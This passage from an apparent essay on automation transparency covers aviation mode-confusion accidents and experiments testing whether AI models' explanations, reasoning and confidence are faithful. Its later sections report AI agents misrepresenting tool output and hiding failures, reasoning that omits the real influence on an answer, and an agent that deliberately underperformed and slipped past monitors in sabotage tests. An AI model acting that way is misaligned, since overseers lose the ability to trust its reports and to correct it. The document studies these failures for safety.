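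The modes that fly a programmed vertical path confused these pilots most. In one of them, the aircraft follows a planned descent. If an unexpected tailwind carries it 150 feet above the path, and it can't stay within that margin without going too fast, the automation stops following the path and controls speed instead. This is an indirect mode change, caused by the wind rather than by the pilot. A message to add drag appears on the unit pilots use to program the route, but only after the problem has developed. A forecast layer could warn them while the aircraft was still on its path.

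The Brazilian pilots most often blamed high workload and poor awareness of the modes (41 answers each), followed by fatigue (31) and lack of knowledge (30). They considered the approach, descent and go-around (an abandoned landing) the riskiest phases, which are also when pilots have the least time to read a report.

### What pilots report

Pilots in the United States can report incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential national database. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, examined 558 reports from 2012 that mentioned automation and found 234 in which it had surprised the crew. Because filing is voluntary and most flights generate no report, the reports can illustrate the kinds of surprises that occur but not how often they happen.

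In 149 of the 234 cases (64%), the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. This agrees with Woods and Sarter's finding that pilots tend to discover surprises from the aircraft's behaviour. Just over half of the surprises happened during arrival and approach.

Trippe and Mauro could identify what triggered the surprise in 213 cases. Pilots' errors in operating the automation contributed to 140 of them (66%). In 73 of those 140, the pilots were trying to carry out an instruction from air traffic control. For example, a controller might change the route and the pilot might enter the change incorrectly, so the automation would follow the route as entered instead of the one the pilot intended.

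In the American reports, controllers noticed the problem before or at the same time as the pilots in 20% of cases, and in 69% of cases where the aircraft had strayed sideways from its course. The Dutch survey, in which no pilot credited air traffic control with discovering a surprise, is therefore misleading on this point. The two methods select different events, since the survey asked for moments when pilots were puzzled, while a pilot probably has more reason to file a report after a controller has pointed out a deviation.

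Trippe and Mauro recommend displays that show the programmed and predicted flight paths more clearly, so that pilots can catch an entry error before the aircraft acts on it. They also recommend better training and simpler instructions from controllers, since no single remedy would deal with all the causes. Incident reports support the idea that a forecast of the flight path is often missing, but they can't establish that pilots would read one.

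### Asiana 214: a label that nobody read

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The day was clear. The runway's glideslope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent visually. A captain who was new to the 777 was flying, an instructor was monitoring, and a relief first officer was observing from a seat behind them.

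The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The times and speeds below come from the report's history of the flight, which Albright reproduces in *Case Study*.

| Time | What happened | What the crew could see or hear |
|---|---|---|
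| 11:26:26 | The aircraft is too high. The pilot selects a mode intended to speed up the descent, but the selected altitude is 3,000 feet, above the aircraft, so the autopilot starts to climb. | New mode labels |
| 11:26:29 to 11:26:33 | The pilot disconnects the autopilot and pulls the thrust levers to idle. The autothrottle enters HOLD mode and stops controlling speed. | "HOLD" in green in front of each pilot |
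| 11:27:15 | At 500 feet, the aircraft is at the right speed (137 knots) and almost on the right path, but is descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. | Airspeed, descent rate, levers at idle |
| 11:27:23 | Speed falls below 132 knots, the reference speed for landing. | Airspeed |
| 11:27:31 | The aircraft is at 219 feet and 122 knots. | Four red lights beside the runway, meaning far too low |
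| 11:27:39 | The aircraft is at 124 feet and 114 knots. | A caution alert |
| 11:27:43 | The instructor pushes the thrust levers forward, too late to climb away. | The instructor calls "speed" |

The autothrottle spent 70 seconds in HOLD. The display showed the mode accurately, but none of the three pilots noticed the change. According to AeroSafety World, an annunciation marked the change for ten seconds. The pilot flying should have called out the new mode but did not, and the instructor was busy changing the flap setting.

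The 777 has a "wake-up" feature that normally switches the autothrottle on when the aircraft gets too slow. Cox (2014), who investigated the accident for the NTSB, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the feature doesn't work in HOLD, an exception Boeing made to give pilots more control over thrust. The pilots couldn't tell this from the label, and all three told investigators afterwards that they had expected the autothrottle to maintain their speed. With landing flaps, the wake-up threshold was 8 knots below the reference speed, or 124 knots. The aircraft was already slower than that 12 seconds before the instructor added thrust, so the feature would have acted before the instructor did if it had worked in HOLD.

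As with other mode labels, pilots had to supply the reasons from memory. The navigation display provided forecasts for part of the problem. It included an arc showing where the aircraft would reach the selected altitude, and an indicator of its position relative to a computed descent path. But the crew had no timely warning about speed, because the low-airspeed alert was meant for cruising flight, where there is plenty of height for a recovery. The NTSB called for an alert suited to the approach, which might take account of speed, altitude and engine response time. Such an alert would in effect contain a forecast, since it would go off while recovery was still possible.

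Switching off both *flight directors*, which display steering guidance, could also have changed the outcome. If both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have returned to speed mode and held 137 knots. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching both off and then turning the instructor's back on, but this crew turned one off while the other stayed on. The pilots could hardly have foreseen the difference this made, because Boeing's manuals for the 777 did not mention the effect of switching both off and on again, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the slides from its public meeting.

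Overtrust reasonably describes part of what went wrong. The NTSB attributed the pilots' poor airspeed monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. The airline's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and Cox writes that the pilots "trusted the automation and relied on it, as they were taught." They trusted one function too much in one mode, which is a failure of what Lee and See call specificity. They would not have learned which function to distrust from a general warning against trusting automation.

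The pilots had few opportunities to learn about the exception. Boeing's manual was unclear about it, the training slides left it out, and the simulator session that demonstrated the wake-up feature did not show when it would fail. One instructor who had encountered the exception in flight taught it to students, including the pilot flying, but the airline never added it to its manuals. KQED reported that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the autothrottle's behaviour before the crash, and that Asiana thought Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to keep controlling speed.

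NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt also rejected the idea that the crew was incompetent. AIN's *Asiana 214* quotes Sumwalt as saying that the pilot expected the aircraft "to do something…it was not designed to do." But even a pilot who misunderstood the autothrottle could have saved the flight by watching the airspeed. The crew expected the automation to protect them because they didn't fully understand it, and that expectation probably led them to check the airspeed less.

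Woods and Sarter warn that hindsight makes accidents like this look baffling, because reviewers can see that all the necessary data was available. Anyone reading the timeline already knows that HOLD was the crucial word, but the crew saw it among many other changes while they ran a checklist, waited for clearance to land and tried to correct their height.

### The 737 MAX: a function that crews could not see

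Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart: Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. In both, the pilots failed to overcome the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's new engines gave it a tendency to pitch up. Boeing designed MCAS to counter this by moving the *stabiliser*, the large surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It was meant to act only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was high enough to risk a stall.

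Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, use the official Indonesian report to reconstruct the first accident:

1. As Lion Air 610 lifted off, a faulty reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor set off the captain's *stick shaker*, which vibrates the controls noisily to warn of a stall. It went on shaking.
2. Seconds later, alerts showed that the left and right instruments disagreed about altitude and airspeed. Another alert concerned the pressure in the system that gives the controls their feel.
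3. The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The first officer had trouble finding it, and there is no evidence that the crew ever completed it.
4. The crew retracted the flaps, which armed MCAS without their knowledge. MCAS used the same faulty reading and pushed the nose down.
5. The captain ordered the flaps partly out again, which stopped MCAS, and corrected the stabiliser. Later the flaps came back up and MCAS resumed.
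6. The captain corrected its effects with a thumb switch through 21 activations, but never mentioned doing so.
7. The captain handed control to the first officer, who did not correct enough. The aircraft dived into the sea.

Warnings in the cockpit alerted the crew to a possible stall and to disagreement between their instruments, and the crew could feel the forward pressure on the controls. But all three layers of reporting on MCAS were missing: nothing indicated that it was active, that it was responding to a high angle-of-attack reading, or that it would pause for five seconds and then push again for as long as the reading stayed high.

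The crew's previous experience could also mislead them. On the earlier 737NG, pulling back on the control column stopped the electric motor that was moving the nose down. On the MAX, this still worked when the autopilot or the older speed trim system was moving the nose down, but not when MCAS was. Barshi, Degani and colleagues point out in *Models of Human-Automation Systems* that no display showed which system was moving the stabiliser, so a pilot could not predict what pulling back would do. The design had the same flaw as the cruise control that surprised Degani on the exit ramp.

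The Lion Air pilots could not have trusted MCAS too much, because they did not know it existed. They may have trusted the column to stop a runaway stabiliser, as it had on the older aircraft, but nobody had told them that it no longer always would. They lacked information, so transparency would have meant telling them that MCAS was there, a more basic step than calibrating their trust in it.

The Ethiopian crew, by contrast, supposedly knew about MCAS and had received refresher training on the procedure for disabling it, according to Barshi and colleagues. Knowing about MCAS in advance was evidently not enough to save the flight. A live display might still have helped, because a crew can know that MCAS exists without realizing that it is active.

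### Would transparency have prevented the MAX accidents?

*The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* (Jamieson and colleagues, 2022) calls the accidents "a catastrophic failure of automation transparency" and draws lessons from them for nuclear power. The description fits Lion Air 610. If a display had named MCAS and shown the conditions under which it activates, the crew could have learned that leaving the flaps out would stop it. Barshi and colleagues believe the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out.

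A display may not have been enough, for three reasons. The crew's confusion began before MCAS activated, when a violent stall warning went off a few feet above the ground. Barshi and colleagues argue that fear and constant noise would have reduced the pilots' working memory, and the first officer's trouble with the checklist is consistent with that. A message about MCAS would also have added to several other alerts that the crew had not resolved.

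The behavior of the controls was also part of the problem. The column always stopped the motor when the motor was moving the nose up, but only sometimes when it was moving the nose down. Barshi and colleagues say this inconsistency would remain confusing even if the display showed MCAS's inputs. They see MCAS's unlimited activations as a separate weakness, because the movements could add up until pilots no longer had the strength to counter them. After the accidents, Boeing limited MCAS to one activation, which protects even a crew that doesn't read the display.

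A report based on the faulty sensor would also have been misleading. It might have explained that MCAS was lowering the nose because the angle of attack was dangerously high. That would have been the real reason for MCAS's action, but the angle reading was wrong, much like the outdated fog warnings in the convoy task. The report would have been consistent with the stick shaker's stall warning. The display would have had to compare the left and right sensors to expose the fault.

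Jamieson and colleagues are therefore right about what the Lion Air crew lacked, but they do not show that supplying it would have been enough. Barshi and colleagues suggest that designers could expose gaps in pilots' understanding through a prominent mode label, an alert or training. No one can test how much each remedy would have helped on those flights.

### Regulators take up the problem

Regulators had known about mode confusion for decades. In April 1994, the crew and the autopilot of a China Airlines Airbus A300 worked against each other on the approach to Nagoya, Japan, and 264 people died in the crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assembled a team of American and European officials with academic advisers. Its report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), covered aircraft from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. The team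 heard "a universal message of concern" about mode awareness on every type it studied.

The team treated these difficulties as failures of the whole aviation system rather than as isolated mistakes by pilots or machines. It blamed, among other things, design and approval processes that paid too little attention to human performance. It asked the FAA and the industry to track the errors and incidents that precede accidents, because accidents themselves are too rare to be a good measure of safety. It also suggested looking for ways to count the errors that crews intercept, which would begin to provide the missing data on successes.

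The team, which had studied the 777 among other aircraft, recommended that the FAA require manuals and training programmes to explain when an autothrottle "will or will not engage". Seventeen years later, at the time of the Asiana accident, the pilots' 777 manual was unclear on this point.

*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reported that a committee of government and industry members set out in 2006 to assess how well airlines had dealt with the known weaknesses, including mode confusion. The committee's final report, in 2013, found that mode confusion was still occurring and that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and hesitated to intervene. After the Asiana 214 crash, the NTSB (2014) issued 27 more recommendations, including 15 to the FAA and two to Boeing. Some concerned rescue services, but others were for clearer training on the autothrottle and more practice in manual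 flying.

The 1996 team also wanted regulators to examine new cockpits for human performance problems as well as workload before approving them. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to avoid changes that need such scrutiny. Boeing kept the MAX as similar as possible to the 737NG to limit new certification work and pilot training, and the Lion Air crew took off without knowing about MCAS.

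## Tests of the machine: whether a learned system's reports are true

After the Asiana and 737 MAX accidents, investigators could work out what the automation had done because engineers had written its rules. Analysts can use such rules to look for surprises before anyone operates the machine. This method, *formal mode analysis*, also shows what a truthful report depends on, but much of it fails when the automation is learned.

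### Searching a scripted system for surprises

In formal mode analysis, an analyst describes a machine as a list of states, with a rule for which state follows each event. The analyst describes the operator's understanding of the machine the same way, usually with fewer states, and runs both descriptions on the same events. Any sequence of events after which the two descriptions don't match is a potential automation surprise.

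Andre and Degani divided the cruise control that surprised Degani into five levels of control, but three states are enough to reproduce the surprise. In *Standby*, the system is on but has no set speed. In *Active*, it holds the set speed. In *Overridden*, the driver is pressing the gas pedal to go faster, and the system will take over again once the car slows to the set speed. The driver believes there are only two states, "I control the speed" and "the car controls the speed", and that the car takes control only when someone presses "set".

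| Event | Machine | Driver's belief | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Standby | I control the speed | Yes |
| The driver presses "set" at 40 mph | Active | The car controls the speed | Yes |
| The driver presses the gas pedal | Overridden | I control the speed | Yes |
| The driver releases the pedal and the car slows to 40 mph | Active | I control the speed | No |

Three machine states and two beliefs make six pairs. These events can produce four of them, and the machine's state and the driver's belief disagree only in the last row. Teaching drivers about the third state would not be enough, because the controls look the same in Standby and Overridden.

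A computer can search millions of states, far more than an analyst can check by hand. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) applied this kind of search to an incident from a NASA simulator study. A captain had armed a function that would level an MD-88 airliner at 5,000 feet. Near that height, the autopilot entered a levelling-off mode by itself and disarmed the function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling-off mode. With nothing left to limit the climb, the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, and the captain remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm."

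Rushby described the autopilot with four pitch modes and a note of whether the levelling function was armed. He represented the pilot's understanding as a single belief, that an armed function stays armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude or the pilot disarms it. A program that tried the events in every order found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds. Rushby then tried a repair that two other researchers had proposed, and the program found that the repair created a new surprise. Fixing that surprise exposed another. After a third change, the program searched all seven states the system could reach and found no disagreement between the autopilot and the pilot's belief.

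The same method can test a display. Rushby imagined a forgetful pilot whose belief could change at any moment, and added a light that was on exactly when the levelling function was armed. When the pilot checked the light before each action, the search found no surprises. The light is reliable because the same variable controls both the light and what the autopilot will do.

The method can't show whether pilots will look at the light, and the eye-tracking studies suggest that many would not. It also tests an assumed version of the pilot's understanding and a simplified version of the machine. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu write that such proofs apply to an "appropriately scaled model" of a system. Rushby did not know whether the description matched the actual MD-88. More work could narrow these gaps, though, because someone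 has the autopilot's rules.

### What does not carry over to a learned model

Andre and Degani say that to predict what a machine will do next, a person needs a complete and accurate model of its states and transitions, awareness of the events that trigger those transitions, and a way to keep track of the current state. Nobody can supply the complete model for learned automation.

A learned driving assistant still has a few listed modes, such as off, available and engaged, and programmers wrote the rules for moving between them. Formal analysis works as well on these modes and rules as it does on a cruise control. But once the assistant is engaged, a neural network chooses the path, and the list of modes does not show which situations the network can handle.

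Suppose the assistant recognises a stopped truck in daylight but not against a low sun. An analyst could add a state called "beyond its competence" to the diagram, but nobody has the rule needed to say when the assistant enters it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps. Designers built these agents to handle varied uses without step-by-step instructions, so "all possible action sequences and failures cannot be listed."

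Designers can add limits to the shell, for example by making the assistant disengage in heavy rain. This creates a real mode that a display can report truthfully, but the limit is only an estimate of where the assistant's competence ends. The assistant may work well in some heavy rain, where the limit would disengage it, and still miss the truck on a clear evening, when the limit doesn't apply.

Updates also can change how a system behaves without changing what it shows the driver. A new version trained on more scenes with a low sun might recognise the truck but be slower to brake for cyclists in tunnels. The label would still read "engaged" and the diagram of modes would be the same, so a search for disagreements would find nothing new. Rushby suggested checking a pilot's understanding of one Airbus type against the rules of another to find out what the pilot would need to relearn. A driver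 whose assistant has been updated needs the same kind of list, but the developer can only test a sample of situations before and after the update and report the differences it happens to find.

In some respects, scripted and learned systems differ only in degree. A scripted system can also be too large to search completely, and the 737 MAX's scripted software acted on a faulty sensor. But the three layers of a report have different bases in the two kinds of system.

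| Layer | Scripted automation | Learned automation | How to test the learned system's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The display can read the variable that controls the action | The displayed text may be a separate output from the action | Change the text and see whether the action changes |
| Reasons | Engineers can look up the rule that applied | The reasons are generated text, or labels on internal activity | Alter the factor cited, or plant a hint and see whether the reasons mention it |
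| Forecast | The display can calculate the result from the rules and current settings | The forecast is itself a learned estimate | Compare stated confidence with actual results, especially on unfamiliar inputs |

### State: a display that does not drive the action

Some of the clearest evidence on state reports comes from driving models called *vision-language-action* models. These take in camera images and data about the car's own motion, write their reasoning in ordinary language, and produce a *trajectory*, the path the car should follow. Showing the operator a line such as "pedestrian ahead, slowing down" could explain what the car is doing and why, but only if the trajectory is related to the text.

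Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether driving models' plans depend on the reasoning they write. They built a large set of driving examples that paired each plan with written reasoning, and compared models with and without various parts of that information. Planning got much worse without data on the car's motion and navigation, but hardly changed without the reasoning. They proposed that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan.

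*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) points out a gap in that experiment. Leaving reasoning out of training can show whether learning to write it improves planning, but not whether a finished model's path depends on the reasoning it has just written. Testing this requires editing the text while keeping the model and the scene fixed.

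*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports such a test on two models, AlpaMayo-1.5 and OpenREAD. The researchers inserted reasoning that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration, all in the same scene. The trajectories were nearly identical whenever the model had either the camera images or the record of the car's motion. Deleting the reasoning also made little difference. OpenREAD's text had a small influence once the researchers removed the images, and AlpaMayo-1.5's had no measurable influence. The paper calls the reasoning "ornamental" and concludes that these models produce it alongside the trajectory rather than as a step towards it.

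The text and the trajectory draw on the same images, so in ordinary traffic they will probably agree most of the time, and an operator will learn to believe the display. The two are more likely to disagree in unusual scenes, where the operator most needs an accurate report.

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) concerns the difference between registering a hazard and acting on it. Earlier researchers had found that some planners barely changed their output when the camera images were badly corrupted, but responded strongly to a change in the car's reported speed. Those results did not show whether the model had failed to register a hazard or had registered it without acting on it. The second fault may be harder for an operator to catch, because a display of detected objects would show the pedestrian and the operator would assume that the car was going to stop.

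Designers can avoid some of this by taking the display's data from a point closer to the action. A screen that draws the trajectory the car is about to follow works like Rushby's light, since the drawing and the steering use the same numbers. With a software agent, ordinary code can log the commands the agent runs, so the operator doesn't have to depend on the agent's own summary. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents misrepresented the output of their tools or concealed failures in their reports. A log would expose many such cases, but it would not reveal the agent's current goal, which the state layer is supposed to include.

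### Reasons: altering the cited factor

An explanation is *faithful* if it names the factors that actually produced the output. An engineer can check this in a scripted system by reading the rule, but researchers have to test a learned system by experiment. The most direct experiment is to change the factor that the explanation cites and see whether the output changes.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, made a mistake about a short piece of code. The code defined a function, randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from zero to one less than the first input, then adds the second, so inputs of 10 and 2 give numbers from 2 to 11. The model usually gave the range as 2 to 9. One possible explanation was that the input names had misled it, in which case neutral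 names should remove the error. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in one of 30 with the names "a" and "b".

The same paper tested explanations based on *features*, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that researchers have separated out with a tool called a sparse autoencoder and labelled with concepts. Karvonen and colleagues gave a second AI model a transcript of some behaviour and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to the features did not improve its predictions, and neither did two other tools that translate internal activity into words. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor.

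In earlier research, these tools had helped uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Their weakness here was that they listed concepts without connecting them. The output usually mentioned both the thing being edited and the behaviour, but one tool's output explicitly linked the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. A display built on such a tool might give an operator an accurate list of concepts active inside the model without showing which of them had produced the recommendation.

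A model can also explain its own answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to propose an edit that would change their own answer, then made the edit and checked whether the answer changed. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured something closer to what an operator needs. An observer sees how a model answered one question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and predicts its answer for a similar patient. The observer does this with and without the model's explanation. If A is the observer's accuracy, the measure is:

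gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

An observer whose accuracy rises from 80% to 86% has gained 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. Across 18 leading models and 7,000 pairs of questions, with other AI models as the observers, this gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Every model's explanations helped, but even with the best ones, most of the observers' errors remained.

Some explanations made the observers' predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it led all five of their observers to the wrong prediction, and between 5% and 15% of explanations met that definition, depending on the model. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the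 four men died in both versions, which the stated principle can't explain.

The two papers also disagree about the effect of model size. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size in one family of openly available models, with a similar trend in another, but saw no clear pattern among commercial models. They suspect that size stops helping once models reach a modest level of ability. If so, extrapolating the 12-point figure to the largest models would be unjustified.

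### Reasons: planting a hint

Altering a cited factor tests only what an explanation includes, so researchers can check for omissions by adding an influence of their own. They give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

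This test works well on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 openly released models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted this rate better than its size did.

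In one kind of hint, the person asking suggests an answer, as often happens at work. The models mentioned these hints 53.9% of the time. An operator who reveals an opinion may therefore get it back as a recommendation whose stated reasons never mention the operator's remark. This is worse than getting no second opinion, because the recommendation looks independent.

Using a keyword search, Young also found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. The search was crude, and a long text has more chances to match. But the difference matters for display design, because an operator who sees only the final answer and its short justification is reading the part that more often leaves out the real influence.

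The percentages need some caution. Young judged the same 10,276 cases by three methods, and the overall rate at which texts acknowledged the hint differed by up to 12.9 percentage points between methods. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from different judges as well as different models, so they can't establish that reasoning has become more faithful. Planted hints may also be unusually easy to deal with. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 points on planted hints but by only 2 on a more general set of questions.

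Tests that use hints mainly expose reasons a model made up to fit an answer it had already reached. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two other ways reasoning text can mislead. A model may need to write the text to reach its answer even though the words don't describe the computation. Researchers test for this by altering or deleting parts of the text and checking whether performance falls as it should. A model may also hide information in its exact choice of words, in which case paraphrasing the text should make the answers worse. Davies and Bearman found that, as of mid-October 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published results from a full set of such tests.

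### Forecast: confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A scripted system can forecast its own behaviour by running its rules forward. In many of the incidents Trippe and Mauro studied, the automation had correctly followed a mistaken entry, so a display of the programmed path would have been accurate. Errors in such a display would come from outside the rules, from a bad sensor or a setting that someone changed later.

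A learned system's forecast is an estimate, often with a level of confidence attached. The system has good *calibration* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, researchers sort its outputs into groups by stated confidence. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

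Here n is the number of outputs in a group and N is the total. A low figure can be misleading. For example, a system might label 1,000 of its outputs "90% confident" when 200 of them concern inputs unlike those in its training data.

| Outputs labelled "90% confident" | Number | Right | Share right | Gap from label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | 800 | 760 | 95% | 5 points |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 200 | 140 | 70% | 20 points |
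| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0 points |

The label is too low for familiar inputs and too high for unfamiliar ones. These errors cancel out across the whole group, so the group's calibration error is zero and the developer could truthfully advertise perfect calibration.

Suppose accepting an error is five times as bad for an operator as making a check. By the earlier rule (check if pL > k), the operator should check whenever the chance of an error is above 20%. The label gives a 10% chance, which matches its overall record, so the operator sensibly checks nothing and accepts all 100 errors. But the chance is 30% for the 200 unfamiliar inputs, and checking just those would have caught 60 of the errors.

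The label's average accuracy can also change without any change to the system. If half of next month's inputs are unfamiliar, the same label will be right only 82.5% of the time. In the Australian vehicle experiments, the experimenters arranged for a 90% label to be right 90% of the time. Nobody can arrange that for a learned system in use. A separate label for unfamiliar inputs would need a reliable way of recognising them, which is again the problem of the unlisted boundary.

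The simplest forecast a system can give is that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions in many fields, which a model may decline to answer. Of the questions the model does not answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly is its "hallucination rate". A model that declines all of those questions has a rate of zero.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high effort, and its Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%.

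Two hypothetical advisers each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first guesses on 59% of the other 30, so it gives about 88 answers, of which 18 are wrong. The second guesses on 4% of them and gives about 71 answers, of which one is wrong. A confident reply is wrong about 20% of the time from the first adviser and less than 2% of the time from the second. An operator used to the second adviser would badly overtrust the first after a switch, even if the screen looked the same.

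The test scores whether a model answers, not how confident it claims to be, so the rate is not a calibration error. The test also covers recall of facts without outside tools, so it is weak evidence of how a model would behave as a route planner or a medical adviser. But the rates vary so widely between models that an operator who has learned what a missing warning means with one model cannot assume it means the same with another.

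### Why imperfect reasoning can still help a monitor

Reasoning text can be useful without being fully faithful. A *monitor*, which may be a person or another AI model, reads it for signs that a system is about to do something harmful, so the text only has to reveal the harm often enough. Mayne and colleagues found that models' accounts of their own answers helped observers more than accounts written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models' own accounts contain some information an outsider lacks. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found gains for human participants as well as AI judges, though the size of the gain depended on how the researchers constructed the test questions.

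At least one practical case supports the reply. Davies and Bearman discuss a hacking incident in which OpenAI's AI agents took unsanctioned action involving Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the activity had it been running. This claim is untested and comes from the company itself, but it is plausible.

Information that helps a monitor may do little for an operator deciding whether to accept a particular output. Suppose a system misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 tasks, and its reasoning reveals this in four of the ten, with no false alarms. A monitor catches four incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. But six of the 996 tasks with innocent-looking reasoning still involve misbehaviour, a rate of 0.6%, compared with 1% across all tasks. An operator who takes innocent-looking reasoning as proof that the system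 behaved properly is overtrusting it.

Models' written reasoning may also be revealing less. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When told to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected and sometimes got past monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text.

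Other developers' results are more mixed. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, but no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling its chain of thought after adjusting for reasoning length. Anthropic's audits continued to find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. Each company uses its own tests and definitions, so outsiders can't yet tell whose reasoning is safest to rely on.

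## Controlled experiments with learned models

Even an accurate report from a model helps only if it changes what the operator does. Experiments can measure this by showing people the model's explanations, confidence or reasoning and counting how many right and wrong outputs they accept.

In several of these experiments, the "AI" was a script that gave wrong answers at predetermined points, much like the advisers in the convoy and vehicle experiments. Participants thought a model was advising them, so the results are still evidence about how people treat AI advice. But in such experiments researchers write both the errors and the explanations, and flaws in a real model's explanations may be harder to detect.

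### Findings from 2018 to 2023

An early hope was that people would use a model better if it was simple enough to understand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) by having 3,800 participants estimate apartment prices with a model's help. The models were functionally identical but differed in whether they used few or many features and whether participants could see how they worked.

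People who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they were no more likely to follow it when doing so would have helped. The version of the paper published in 2021 also reported that they were worse at catching the model's large mistakes.

If a model is more accurate than its users, explanations can improve their results just by making them agree with it more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reduced this effect by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. On three datasets, people with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

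*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports a more encouraging result. People had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 participants in the first experiment also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and this path went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

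The highlighted path did not detectably reduce overreliance in small or medium mazes, but it did in large ones (50 squares by 50). Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by saying that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, much like the simple model of checking (pL > k). People can solve a small maze themselves, so the path saves them little effort. In a large maze, following a highlighted line is far easier than searching for the exit. When another 170 people got the same path as written directions ("left, left, up, right"), they accepted about as many wrong answers as people with no explanation. Raising the reward from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced overreliance.

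In a further test, the highlighting turned blue after the path crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People will reject an error they can plainly see, but this display requires a system that can recognise its own mistakes. Such a system would not need to show users its wrong answers.

### Making people decide first

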